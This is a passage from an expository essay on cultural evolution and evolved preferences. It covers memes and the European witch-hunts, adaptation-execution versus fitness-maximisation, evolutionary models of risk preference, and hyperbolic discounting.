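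Dennett took up the idea in the 1990s. When something looks designed, he asks who benefits, and he warns against assuming that the beneficiaries must be the people involved. He compares memes to the microbes in a human body, most of which are harmless or useful, though a few are parasites. The psychologist Susan Blackmore developed the idea further in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She judged memes by how accurately they copy, how many copies they leave and how long they last, and concluded that they are replicators, though less effective ones than genes. She also proposed that memes have influenced human genes, because once people began to imitate each other, selection favoured those who were good at choosing what to imitate.

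According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, most cultural evolution researchers now dismiss the term "meme". Many still think selection affects culture, but they usually look for ways a custom benefits a group. Dawkins made the more unusual claim that a cultural item can become common because of its effects on its own transmission, even when it harms the people who hold it.

### When a harmful belief can spread

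Suppose that people who hold a rare belief have 20% fewer children than everyone else, and that all of their children inherit the belief. Each holder also converts c other people before having children, and the converts then have fewer children too. If the population is otherwise stable, one holder becomes 1 + c holders, who leave 0.8(1 + c) holders in the next generation. The belief spreads only if

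0.8(1 + c) > 1,

which means that c must be more than 0.25. A hundred holders would have to make more than 25 converts per generation.

If c is 0.3, the number of holders grows by 4% per generation while the belief is rare. Each holder makes fewer converts later, because fewer people are left to convert. But if that number falls only in proportion to the share of people without the belief, the belief eventually reaches everyone, and the whole population then has 20% fewer children. As with the driving allele, later effects on the population don't influence the belief's spread.

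A belief that reduces its holders' number of children by a fraction s spreads only if each holder converts, on average, more than s/(1 − s) other people. If the belief halves the number of children, each holder has to convert more than one person. The threshold is higher if some children reject their parents' belief. For example, if a belief reduces the number of children by 20% and only 90% of them inherit it, each holder has to convert about 0.39 others.

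The threshold also depends on the timing of conversion. If holders convert members of the next generation instead of their own, the threshold is s, or 0.2 in the first example. A belief in celibacy can last this way. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* lists vows of celibacy among the behaviours that conflict with people's own interests. Celibate people leave no children to inherit the belief, but a religious order can continue if each member recruits, on average, one younger person.

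The calculation leaves out why people convert. The belief might make its holders preach, or a king might threaten anyone who rejects it. Before treating the belief as the agent, a researcher would have to show that some feature of the belief causes the conversions, and that the belief has this feature for some reason other than its benefit to somebody.

### The European witch-hunts

Mary Midgley, the philosopher who objected to selfish genes, argued against memes by citing the European witch-hunts, which she thought only people's intentions could explain. *'Viral' Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) uses the same events to defend memes, and is probably the most detailed argument that a harmful belief spread for its own benefit.

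Europeans killed tens of thousands of people as witches between 1430 and 1750. Many societies have believed in harmful magic, but Europeans gradually combined this belief with several others, and some of the additions made it easy for one trial to lead to more:

- Witches attended gatherings called sabbats, so every witch could identify others.
- Witches could fly, so the others might live a long way away.
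- Witchcraft was secret and exceptionally dangerous, so courts could ignore the usual limits on torture.

An interrogator who believed all this could torture one suspect into naming many more, some of them in other towns. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that nobody put the beliefs together for this purpose. Ideas about witches varied from place to place, and the versions that happened to cause larger hunts attracted more attention, so people elsewhere adopted them. In Holland, where people imagined the sabbat as a modest dance nearby, if they thought of it at all, a hunt was unlikely to lead to more than a few executions. In the German town of Wiesensteig, reports of a sabbat attended by dozens of witches led to 62 executions in 1562, which encouraged large hunts elsewhere.

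The hunt around Trier, in about 1590, was larger still. Interrogators had previously been satisfied when a suspect named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect in this hunt named 60. The hundreds of victims included Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials himself. News sheets and sermons described the events across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a handbook. Trier never had another hunt on that scale, but other cities went on to hold large hunts with the same belief in huge sabbats, reliance on children's testimony and low standards of proof.

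Some people deliberately tried to spread witch-hunting. The friar Heinrich Kramer wrote the *Hammer of Witches* (1487) to persuade others to join him, but he mentioned the sabbat only in passing, and a long lull in the hunts followed. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he didn't realise how useful the sabbat would be to his cause. This is some evidence against deliberate design, though later writers may have understood the sabbat's usefulness better than Kramer did.

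From the 1630s, the witch hunts became smaller. The largest had provoked criticism of how courts conducted the trials, and Hofhuis and Boudry compare this to a disease that kills its hosts before they can infect anyone else. Hofhuis has since extended the argument into a book, *The Evolutionary History of Witch-hunting*.

### Did anyone benefit?

Hofhuis and Boudry find little evidence that any of the motives earlier writers suggested explains the witch hunts in general. Those writers looked for people who gained from the hunts, and suggested that the rich wanted to distract the poor, men wanted to control women, city elites wanted to control peasants, or courts wanted the victims' property. In the surviving documents, the persecutors discuss the danger from witches and how to stop it. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made the accusations. The persecutors rarely received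 the victims' property, and the trials were expensive. The large hunts in Europe also made tension in communities worse, although some anthropologists thought that hunting witches relieved it.

This evidence counts against a deliberate plan, but people can benefit from something without planning it. *Witch Trials*, by the economists Leeson and Russ (2017), argues that Catholic and Protestant churches were competing for followers. It uses data on more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries and on over 400 conflicts between Catholics and Protestants, and finds more trials where the churches competed more intensely. The Economic History Society's *The witch craze of 16th 17th century Europe* says that each church advertised its power to protect people from Satan and concentrated on contested areas, much as American political parties concentrate on states that either could win.

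Other economists had linked the witch trials to bad weather or weak central governments, according to The Economist's *Toil and trouble*. Leeson and Russ report that neither mattered much compared with religious competition.

The timing of witch trials gives their explanation some support. According to VoxEU's *Witch hunts western world past and present*, the Catholic Church mostly avoided holding witch trials until it faced competition in the sixteenth century. But the new concept of witchcraft first appeared in the western Alps in the fifteenth century, before the Reformation, so competition can't explain its origin. Religious conflict might also have produced the correlation by making people more afraid of the Devil. And the hunt at Trier was poor advertising for a Catholic city, since Protestants used it to discredit the city.

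Both explanations could be partly right. Competition may explain where officials were willing to hold trials, while people's beliefs may explain why some trials turned into huge hunts. Historians could test this by comparing contested regions where people believed in large sabbats with those where they didn't. If competition alone determined the size of hunts, they should have been about the same size in both.

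A different objection is that the word "meme" adds nothing. Margaret Farrell, a doctoral student in the philosophy of science, argues in Nautilus that torture and forced accusations already explain why the trials multiplied. She concludes that calling the beliefs selfish only restates the fact that they reinforced themselves. She suggests that conformity may have made some people act as if they believed in local witches when they didn't. She also suggests using epidemiologists' models of disease, which need a rate of infection but no memes. The calculation about converts above is a simple model of this kind.

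Farrell is right about a single hunt, but torture alone doesn't explain why ideas about witches changed from one hunt to the next in ways that made later hunts larger. Selection could explain this, if people were more likely to adopt the ideas behind large hunts. So far the evidence comes mainly from famous hunts, which are the most likely to have been influential. A fair test would also count the large hunts that nobody imitated, and the ideas that spread widely without causing large hunts.

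Witchcraft beliefs in other places may not be parasites. *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* finds that they are more widespread in countries with weak institutions, where they may help to maintain order, although they probably also damage trust and increase anxiety. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* reports that people who practise magic there say they use it to help others with their problems. But Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, doubt that benefits can explain why so many small societies blame death and misfortune on other people's hidden malice, because the costs seem far greater. In another paper, Boudry and Hofhuis themselves reject the view that all culture consists of selfish agents, and limit the claim to certain systems of false belief.

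### Copying and reconstruction

If a belief is to count as a replicator, people have to copy it fairly accurately. Suppose that a story passes along a line of people, each of whom has a 95% chance of repeating a given detail correctly, and that nobody restores a lost detail. After 50 steps the chance that the detail is still correct is

0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%.

Each person would have to be 98.6% accurate for even half of the details to survive. Retold stories quickly lose their details in experiments, which suggests that people are much less accurate. Yet some folktales have stayed recognisable for centuries, so something other than accurate copying must be keeping them stable.

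The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people mostly reconstruct ideas from what they see and hear, using what they already know. Suppose someone writes "recieve" in a note and asks a friend to copy it out. The friend writes "receive", and so does everyone who copies the note after that. The later notes all match, and each one caused the next, but the correct spelling came from what the friend already knew. Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) argues that a chain of very similar items can therefore exist without the kind of inheritance that memes require, so high fidelity needs explaining and can't itself be the explanation.

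Sperber and others call this tendency cultural attraction. An attractor is a version that people tend to arrive at even when they start from something different. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* reports on an experiment in which participants passed on descriptions of everyday events. They turned details such as opening a door and sitting down at a table into "he went to a restaurant", a phrase that wasn't in the original. Participants made the same kind of change independently because they all knew how restaurants work.

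This is a problem for treating the meme as the agent. If the friend's knowledge of spelling explains why "receive" is so common, there is no need to mention anything the written word does to promote itself. Sperber and the cognitive scientist Nicolas Claidière, quoted in Heintz (2007), say that culture spreads by many independent mechanisms, none of them "a robust replication mechanism".

Blackmore has a partial answer. A cook who tastes a soup and tries to reproduce it will make mistakes, and anyone who learns from that soup will inherit them. But if the cook works from a written recipe and passes that on, the next cook starts from the original instructions. Writing makes some lines of copying far more reliable, but readers still have to interpret the text, and two people can read the same handbook on witches and come away with different beliefs.

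Attraction can become an empty explanation too, if researchers call whatever people end up believing an attractor. They need to predict the attractor beforehand. *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* tested the prediction that information about a group's traits would drift towards what people believe about the general population. The results didn't support this, possibly because the way participants recorded their answers pushed all the values down.

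Researchers can also test selection and reconstruction separately. In the singing experiment in *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025), participants choose a melody from those available nearby and sing it, and others then hear their version. To remove selection, the researchers assign participants a random melody to sing. To remove the singers' biases, the researchers pass on the chosen melody itself, with random errors about as large as those singers make. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) notes that experiments have found evidence of both processes, and that which one matters more depends on the kind of information.

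### An experiment on costly ideas

In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether an appealing but wasteful idea can survive even when people learn from whoever does best. They arranged 480 people in 40 chains, each with four generations of three. Participants fed nine plants on a screen, using up to 16 nutrients. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10. The score depended on how many plants received at least one nutrient, on luck and on the total cost. Colour affected only the cost, so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 units.

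Each person had six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation. People in later generations saw the advice and final scores of three predecessors, and chose one to learn from. The plants were all grey in half of the chains and coloured in the other half. The colours tempted people to match the nutrients to the plants, for example by giving a purple plant one red nutrient and one blue. Doing this for all nine plants takes 98 units, which lowers the average score from 774 to 694.

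| | Grey plants | Coloured plants |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score per generation | +17.2 | +2.7 (not significant) |
| Average change in cost per generation | −5.5 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Learners who chose the highest scorer | 72% | 78% |
| Learners whose first attempt exactly repeated the solution they inherited | 14.4% | 18.3% |
| Times the most common final solution occurred, out of 240 | 7 | 38 |

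People with coloured plants were just as willing to learn from the highest scorer, but they had less variety to choose from. They tried fewer different solutions, and these were more alike, even between chains that had no contact. Most learners didn't begin by repeating exactly what they had inherited. So the colour-matching solution was common partly because many people independently found it plausible, as we would expect if it was an attractor.

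The experiment shows that a costly practice can persist without benefiting anyone. Magic and folk medicine often rely on a similar resemblance between a remedy and its target. But the explanation is about what people expect to work, and doesn't require the practice to have evolved a way to promote itself. The experiment was also short, and the average bonus was only £1.80, so people may abandon a wasteful practice sooner when it costs them more.

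### Selection without exact copies

Sperber and other critics concluded that selection can't explain much about culture, because copying is too inaccurate. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accept the critics' premises for the sake of argument and use three models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

In a model by Henrich and Boyd, people's beliefs about the Moon lie on a scale from 0, for a conscious being with moods, to 1, for a big rock. Intermediate beliefs, such as that the Moon is conscious only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, are possible but hard to take seriously. Learners who meet one infer something closer to one end of the scale, so the two ends act as attractors. In the simulation, learners move halfway to 0 if the other person's belief is below 0.6 and halfway to 1 if it is above. They are also slightly more likely to learn from people near 1.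 Within a few rounds nearly everyone is close to one end, and the slight preference then gradually spreads the view that the Moon is a rock. So strong attractors can create distinct alternatives for selection to act on, but there must be at least two, because with only one everyone would end up with the same belief whoever they learned from.

In another model, beliefs can last even when people often misunderstand each other. Suppose a learner mistakes belief A for belief B, or B for A, 20% of the time. If everyone starts with A and each learner copies one person, 80% believe A in the next round and 68% in the round after that, and the population soon divides evenly. Now suppose each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems more common, choosing at random if there is a tie. About 98% of the first learners then adopt A, and the population settles at about 97%, because individual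 mistakes mostly cancel out. The story in the earlier calculation lost its details because each person heard it from only one other person.

The third model has no exact copies at all. Everyone in a group of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person, perhaps the best maker of arrows. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but the copies vary, and β measures how much. Average skill changes in each round by

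−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill therefore improves when N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, the group needs at least 84 learners. If the copies vary twice as much, seven learners are enough. A few people in a large group will make lucky mistakes that improve on the original, and everyone can learn from the best of these in the next round. Henrich used the same model to argue that people in Tasmania lost some of their technology after their population fell.

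These models support cultural selection but give little support to memes. In the arrow model, no particular idea survives from one round to the next, so there is nothing that could have an interest in surviving. This is similar to Godfrey-Smith's point that plants could evolve without replicators. The improvement in the arrows also benefits people, because they choose whom to copy by the quality of their arrows. A population that follows the majority will preserve a harmful belief as readily as a useful one, so a harmful belief's survival isn't enough to show that it has any special power to spread.

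### Comparing memes with genes

| | Genes | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A stretch of DNA, although its boundaries depend partly on the question | No agreed unit: the sabbat, or the whole concept of witchcraft, might be one |
| Copying | Very accurate, with a mutation rate of around one in a million in Henrich and Boyd's example | Often inaccurate, with people filling gaps from what they know |
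| Variation | Mutations don't arise because they would be useful | People change ideas deliberately, and may all change them in the same direction |
| Route | Mostly from parent to offspring | From parents, friends, strangers and books |
| Main rival explanations | The organism's fitness, or chance | People's interests, conformity, attraction, benefits to a group, or chance |

A harmful meme can spread more easily than a harmful gene because it doesn't have to pass from parent to child. A belief can gain thousands of holders before any of them has a child. The other differences between memes and genes make it harder to tell when this has happened. A biologist who suspects that an allele is driving can cross two mice and count how many of their offspring carry it. A historian can't run a similar experiment on belief in the sabbat, and has to rule out many more alternative explanations for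 its spread.

### If memes are not replicators

Even if Sperber is right that people rarely copy ideas the way cells copy DNA, researchers can still record which versions of a belief become more common and ask why. Hofhuis and Boudry's explanation of the witch-hunts requires only that people who heard about a large hunt tended to end up with beliefs similar to those behind it. It would still work if each person had reconstructed the idea of the sabbat from a sermon and a few older fears.

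Without replicators, though, it is harder to say what the agent is. Gardner and Welch could treat a physical copy of a gene as an agent because biologists can, at least in principle, trace which copies came from which. Such tracing is seldom possible for a belief that someone has pieced together from many conversations. Hofhuis and Boudry accept that beliefs have no real agency, and treat them as agents only to aid understanding.

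Treating a meme as an agent works best for something like a chain letter, which contains instructions to send out copies and a threat of bad luck for readers who don't. People copy the words almost unchanged, and a researcher can collect different versions and see whether those with worse threats produce more copies. If they do, it is reasonable to say that the letter behaves as if it wanted people to copy it, because this description lets the researcher predict which future versions people will copy most.

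## Telling what people want from what evolution favoured

People really do want things, unlike a chain letter, which can only behave as if it wanted people to copy it. What people want often differs from what would leave them the most descendants. So it can be wrong to say that a person is trying to maximise fitness, even though natural selection shaped the person's brain.

### Three quantities

Suppose a couple could raise four children but want two, and use contraception after the second. Writers often confuse three quantities relevant to this choice.

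An allele spreads when its share of all copies of a gene in the population rises. Each copy in a parent has a one-in-two chance of being passed to a given child, so on average it leaves two copies if the couple have four children and one if they have two. The alleles of a couple with two children therefore lose share to those of people with larger families. But if every couple halved the size of its family, the next generation would be smaller than otherwise, and no allele would gain share as a result.

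Inclusive fitness describes one organism and also counts its effects on relatives. Having two fewer children lowers each parent's inclusive fitness by two children, unless the parent uses the time saved to help relatives. A full sister's extra children count half as much as one's own, so a parent would have to help her raise four more to make up the loss.

Utility represents the couple's ranking of the options. They prefer having two children to having four, so having two has the higher utility. If another couple wanted as many children as possible, their utility would rise with each child, but that preference would not follow from the fact that they evolved.

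The allele's spread and the organism's fitness can also diverge, as with the driving allele D, which spreads at its carriers' expense.

Contraception may now be changing which alleles spread. If inherited differences affect how much people want children, alleles that strengthen that desire have an advantage when people who don't want large families can avoid having them. Later generations might then want more children. This wouldn't explain what a couple using contraception want today, because selection on their ancestors shaped their brains.

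### Executing adaptations

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides say organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", in a sentence quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. An organism inherits adaptations because they helped its ancestors reproduce, and it follows them whether or not they still lead to more offspring.

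An adaptation can be flexible. A cleaner fish usually starts life as a female and becomes male if it is the largest in its group. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) say the adaptation is the rule for changing sex, along with the organs each sex needs. So an animal can adjust its behaviour sensibly to its circumstances without having fitness as its goal.

Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against researchers who explained human behaviour by its present effects on reproduction. Robin Dunbar had suggested that social behaviour varies within a species because one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", has different results in different conditions. Austin Hughes thought that a biological explanation of a widespread behaviour had to refer to its current contribution to inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides reply that present benefits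 can't explain a design that selection produced in the past. They think their opponents mistake evolution's tendency to increase fitness for a goal in the minds of the organisms it produces.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made the idea popular online. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and that the brain doesn't check whether sex could lead to a pregnancy before making it pleasurable. He explains this by the order in which abilities evolved. Early animals couldn't foresee that eating fat in autumn would help them have young the next year, so selection favoured brains that made fat taste good. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed, and a single desire for descendants never replaced these older rewards.

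Some critics say the contrast between maximising fitness and executing adaptations is false. In their view, organisms maximise fitness by executing adaptations, much as a chess program maximises its chance of winning by executing instructions. But a chess program scores the positions it considers and chooses its moves by that score, while people don't seem to calculate their fitness at all. The critics can say instead that people do what would have maximised fitness in their ancestors' world. This predicts the same behaviour as adaptation execution, so the disagreement is only about words unless someone claims that behaviour will keep maximising fitness after the world changes.

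### Testing the two views in a changed environment

Both views usually predict the same behaviour when an animal lives in the conditions its ancestors faced. To tell the views apart, researchers need a case where a cue that used to go with reproductive success no longer does. An organism that maximises fitness should stop following the cue, provided it has the information and the time to learn, while one that executes an adaptation should keep following it. The experiment with the mouse and the icy floor used similar reasoning.

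The LessWrong Wiki argues that if taste followed fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Most people don't experience this, but diet isn't an ideal test, because heart disease at 65 has little effect on how many children someone has. A researcher would first need to show that the diet reduces reproduction.

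Tooby and Cosmides use the Israeli kibbutz as another example. Unrelated children grew up together in communal nurseries, and as adults they avoided one another as sexual partners. This may be due to an adaptation against incest that responds to a shared childhood, which in the past usually meant kinship. The adults knew they weren't related, so a fitness-maximiser would have had no reason to rule out these partners. Researchers would still have to exclude other explanations, such as disapproval from the community.

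Total population growth is a poor test of whether people have been good at maximising fitness. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in 10,000 years, or roughly 1.7% per generation if a generation lasts 25 years. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people have reproduced very successfully on average, but they attribute most or all of the growth to better food production, public health and medicine. These could have increased the population even if most other human behaviour had stopped helping people to reproduce.

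Small families aren't clear evidence against fitness maximisation, because parents who have fewer children can give each of them more, and may end up with more grandchildren. For this to explain small families, children who grow up in them must go on to have many more children of their own. Suppose that people from families of four children have 1.8 children each, which gives their parents 7.2 grandchildren. A couple with two children would do as well only if each of those children had 3.6. If they had far fewer, extra grandchildren couldn't explain the small family. Even if they did have 3.6, the parents might have cared only about giving each child a good life.

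### Smoking among the Efe

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, discusses smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. Tobacco and cannabis had reached them only recently. According to figures Symons takes from a 1985 study by Bailey, about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, and it did obvious damage to their health. Bailey knew of Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day. They spent 11 hours getting enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours.

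Heavy smokers passed up many chances to earn food and goods. Among the men, smokers tended to have less wealth, and wealthier men were more likely to get wives.

Symons doesn't think evolutionary biologists need to explain this away. The drugs act on brain systems that evolved before the Efe had any tobacco, so there is no reason to expect smoking to increase fitness. He thinks the way to learn about those systems is to find out what the drugs do to the brain.

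By his account, his opponents typically respond to such data by looking for a hidden benefit. There may be one. For instance, trips to the village might maintain friendships that help a family through a bad season, or nicotine might protect smokers against parasites.

Bailey's figures make a hidden benefit seem unlikely but don't rule it out. Smoking may have made men poorer, or poorer men may have smoked more. The two correlations also don't prove that smokers had fewer wives, since smoking can be correlated with low wealth, and high wealth with having wives, even when smoking and having wives are unrelated. A more direct test would compare how many surviving children smokers and non-smokers had.

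Symons warns, however, that such counts rarely show what a trait evolved to do. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they are the most seriously ill. We could count children to learn whether smoking lowers fitness among the Efe, but we would need other evidence to learn why they want to smoke.

### Why people want things other than offspring

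People value food, comfort and much else for their own sake, even though selection depends only on reproduction. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) attributes this to how little an individual can learn from its own offspring.

Suppose a woman can gather food in either of two valleys that are new to her. Each of her children would have a 60% chance of surviving in the better valley and a 50% chance in the other. Even if she could raise four children in each, she would have more survivors in the better valley only 48% of the time, and more in the worse one 26% of the time. If she instead judges the valleys by how much good food she finds, every trip gives her useful evidence. Her liking for the food reflects the effect it had on the reproduction of thousands of her ancestors.

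Yudkowsky attributes people's many separate desires mainly to evolution's inability to redesign a brain from scratch. Robson's argument doesn't depend on that inability, because even an excellent designer would have a reason to give people desires for food and safety instead of leaving them to judge every choice by its effect on their own few children.

Assigning a value to each option also means a brain has less to store. Twenty foods make 190 possible pairs, so a brain that stored the better food in each pair would need 190 instructions. A brain that gave each food a value would need only 20 values and a way to compare them.

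The value an animal places on an option can change. In one of Robson's models, an animal chooses between two options drawn at random from the same range, and each feels either "good" or "bad". If both feel the same, it guesses. When half of all possible options feel good, the animal picks the worse one 25% of the time. When only a tenth feel good, most pairs feel equally bad and the error rate rises to 41%. An animal whose surroundings improve will therefore choose better if its standards rise too.

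Robson connects this to an experiment in which monkeys' neurons responded to the better of two rewards. They responded strongly to a middling reward when the alternative was worse, but weakly when it was better. The same idea may also help explain why people who win a lottery are soon only slightly happier than everyone else. How good something feels is therefore an unreliable measure of how much it adds to fitness.

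### When selection favours expected utility

To model choices under risk, economists usually need to know how far apart utility numbers are, as well as their order. They calculate a gamble's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. Someone has expected-utility preferences if one set of utility numbers, used this way, fits all their choices between gambles.

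Robson shows that selection can produce such preferences when each individual's luck is independent of the others'. In a large population, good and bad luck then average out, and the type with the highest expected number of offspring grows fastest. The utility of an amount of food is the expected number of offspring it leads to.

Selection can make animals cautious about food. Suppose an animal has an average of 0.6 offspring if it gets one unit of food, 1.2 if it gets two and 1.5 if it gets three. It can take two units for certain or gamble on an equal chance of one or three. Both options provide two units on average, but the gamble leads to an average of only 1.05 offspring, so selection favours animals that refuse it.

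The result can change if everyone has the same luck. Suppose each member of a safe type leaves 1.2 offspring, each member of a risky type leaves 0.5 or 2.2 with equal chance, and offspring are always the same type as their parents.

| | Safe type | Risky type |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring after bad luck | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Offspring after good luck | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Growth per generation if luck is separate | 1.2 | 1.35 |
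| Long-run growth per generation if luck is shared | 1.2 | About 1.05 |

If each individual's luck is independent, half of the risky type leave 0.5 offspring in each generation and half leave 2.2, so the type's numbers multiply by the average, 1.35, each generation.

If luck is shared, perhaps because it depends on the weather, all members of the type leave 0.5 offspring each in a bad generation and 2.2 in a good one. One bad and one good generation together multiply the type's numbers by 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, an average factor of √1.1, or about 1.05, per generation. The safe type multiplies by 1.44 over the same two generations.

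The expected size of the risky type still grows by a factor of 1.35 per generation when luck is shared. After ten generations it is 20 times the starting number, compared with six times for the safe type. But this average depends heavily on a few possible histories with long runs of good luck. With five good generations and five bad, the risky type grows only 1.6-fold. The risky type has a 38% chance of being ahead of the safe type after ten generations, and only about a 3% chance after 100.

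Heller and Nehama credit Lewontin and Cohen (1969) with the discovery that separate risks give faster long-run growth than shared risks with the same odds. Robson's general rule covers both kinds. For each set of conditions that everyone might share, such as a wet year or a dry one, we calculate the type's average number of offspring and take the logarithm. Selection favours the type for which

the sum of (probability of the conditions) × ln(average offspring in those conditions)

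is highest.

In the example, an individual should therefore take the gamble if its outcome is independent of everyone else's, and refuse it if everyone gets the same outcome. Its own chances are the same either way, so no utility function that depends only on its own offspring can fit both choices. Selection would favour individuals who cared whether other people faced the same outcome.

A type that mixes its behaviour can do better still. Suppose luck is shared, and each member gambles with a probability of 26% and otherwise plays safe. The type then grows by a factor of about 1.22 per generation, slightly faster than if everyone played safe. This is also inconsistent with maximising expected utility, because choosing at random between two options never has a higher expected utility than choosing the better one.

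Robson describes a similar example about squirrels from Theodore Bergstrom's work. A squirrel that gathers enough nuts for a long winter has a 50% chance of surviving the autumn, because gathering is dangerous. One that gathers only enough for a short winter has a 75% chance, but dies if the winter is long. If one winter in ten is long, the most successful type is one whose members each have a 30% chance of preparing for a long winter. Most of its members die when the winter is long, but the type survives.

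Later models complicate these conclusions. In the model in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, shared changes in birth and death rates lead to expected-utility preferences that treat shared and separate risks alike, while natural disasters that suddenly reduce the population lead to preferences that expected utility can't represent. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, show that under some conditions, shared variation in the fertility of the young speeds up population growth, while the same kind of variation among the old slows it down.

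Selection doesn't guarantee preferences that follow the rules of expected utility, and a person who breaks those rules isn't necessarily making a mistake by evolutionary standards. Researchers could test for an evolved dislike of shared risk by offering people the same odds in a private lottery and in one where everyone wins or loses together. They would have to rule out ordinary reasons for treating the lotteries differently, such as envy or the hope that a lucky neighbour will help.

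### Stanovich's rebellion

In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that people can pursue their own goals even when these conflict with those of genes and memes. Dawkins had similarly ended *The Selfish Gene* by telling readers to rebel against selfish replicators. The publisher's summary, quoted in *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)*, says that genes and memes have no interest in people except as a means of replication. Quick, reflexive thinking usually dominates the slower thinking people need to act on their own goals. The remedy is to reflect on what one wants. A man might ask whether he would still want an expensive car if nobody had taught him to associate it with success, and whether buying one fits with his other aims.

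A commenter on the review objects that a person's desires also come from genes and memes, as well as from chance, disease and manipulation by other people. On this view, siding with one's own desires doesn't free a person from these influences. Reflection doesn't either, because genes helped build the brain that reflects and people learn many of their standards of reasoning from their culture.

Another reader replies that people also learn values from experience, so some of what they want comes from neither genes nor memes. This may be true, but Stanovich's argument doesn't depend on it, because a goal can belong to someone even if it came from somewhere else. Suppose a woman learns to love the violin from her father, who later tells her to give it up and study law. If she keeps playing, she is pursuing her own goal against his wishes, although she would never have had it without him.

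We can tell whose goal something is by asking whose choices it guides. A couple who want two children will compare methods of contraception and switch if one fails, which none of their genes can do. The desire for a small family is therefore the couple's, whatever combination of genes, upbringing and house prices produced it.

A third reader asks how people could know that their considered goals weren't just a more sophisticated way of spreading their genes and memes. For genes, we can look at the results. A couple who decide to have no children and do nothing to help their relatives reproduce have chosen a poor strategy for spreading their genes. The question is harder for memes, because any idea the couple act on might count as one. If every possible choice would count as spreading some meme, then saying that the couple's goals are just a way of spreading memes explains no more than a constant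 utility function does.

The origin of a belief can be a reason to give it up. Suppose a man fears the curse in a chain letter, then learns that the letter became common because curses frighten people into making copies. He has less reason to believe in the curse, since the letter would have spread whether or not the curse was real. This reasoning doesn't apply to a taste for chocolate, which can't be true or false. Yudkowsky accepts that his liking for novelty and elegance came from evolution, and sees no reason to give it up.

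Many desires rest on beliefs, though, and reflection may not reveal which beliefs are false. Peter Binsfeld, the bishop who took part in the witch-hunt at Trier, thought about witchcraft carefully enough to write a handbook on it. The goal of finding witches was his own if a goal belongs to the person whose choices it guides, but he had it because he believed in a danger that did not exist.

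## Modelling a person as several competing drives

A goal belongs to the person whose choices it guides, but one person's choices can point to different goals. A philosopher's review of the book *Breakdown of Will* describes someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to work that evening but drinks in the afternoon. We can model him as one agent whose preferences change, as a series of agents who each control him for a while, or as several drives that are all present at once. A drive here is a motive that can conflict with a person's other motives, and is unrelated to gene drive.

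### Choices that reverse with time

Suppose someone values a reward at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). The larger reward below always comes three days after the smaller one.

| Choice | Value of 50 | Value of 100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 now or 100 in three days | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 in two days or 100 in five | 16.7 | 16.7 | Neither |
| 50 in ten days or 100 in thirteen | 4.5 | 7.1 | 100 |

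This is hyperbolic discounting. A reward loses half its value over the first day of delay but only a twelfth of its remaining value over the eleventh, so a three-day wait matters much more if it starts now than if it starts later.

Economists' standard model is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value each day. If that fraction is the same for both rewards, adding ten days to both delays shrinks their values by the same factor, so the preference between them can't reverse. It can reverse if people discount small rewards more steeply than large ones. For example, if a reward of 50 loses 40% of its value per day and a reward of 100 loses only 25%, 50 now is worth more than 100 in three days (50 to 42), but 100 in thirteen days is worth more than 50 in ten (2.4 to 0.3). A reversal therefore doesn't prove that someone's discounting is hyperbolic.

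### How often people reverse

In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) offered 36 people choices between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. As both delays shortened, 34 switched from the larger reward to the smaller. The psychiatrist George Ainslie reports in *Cardinal Anomalies* (2015) that other animals also switch in this way. He reports that people regularly do so when the reward is relief from a loud noise, or money that arrives over weeks, months or years, but didn't when experimenters paid them small sums during a single session.

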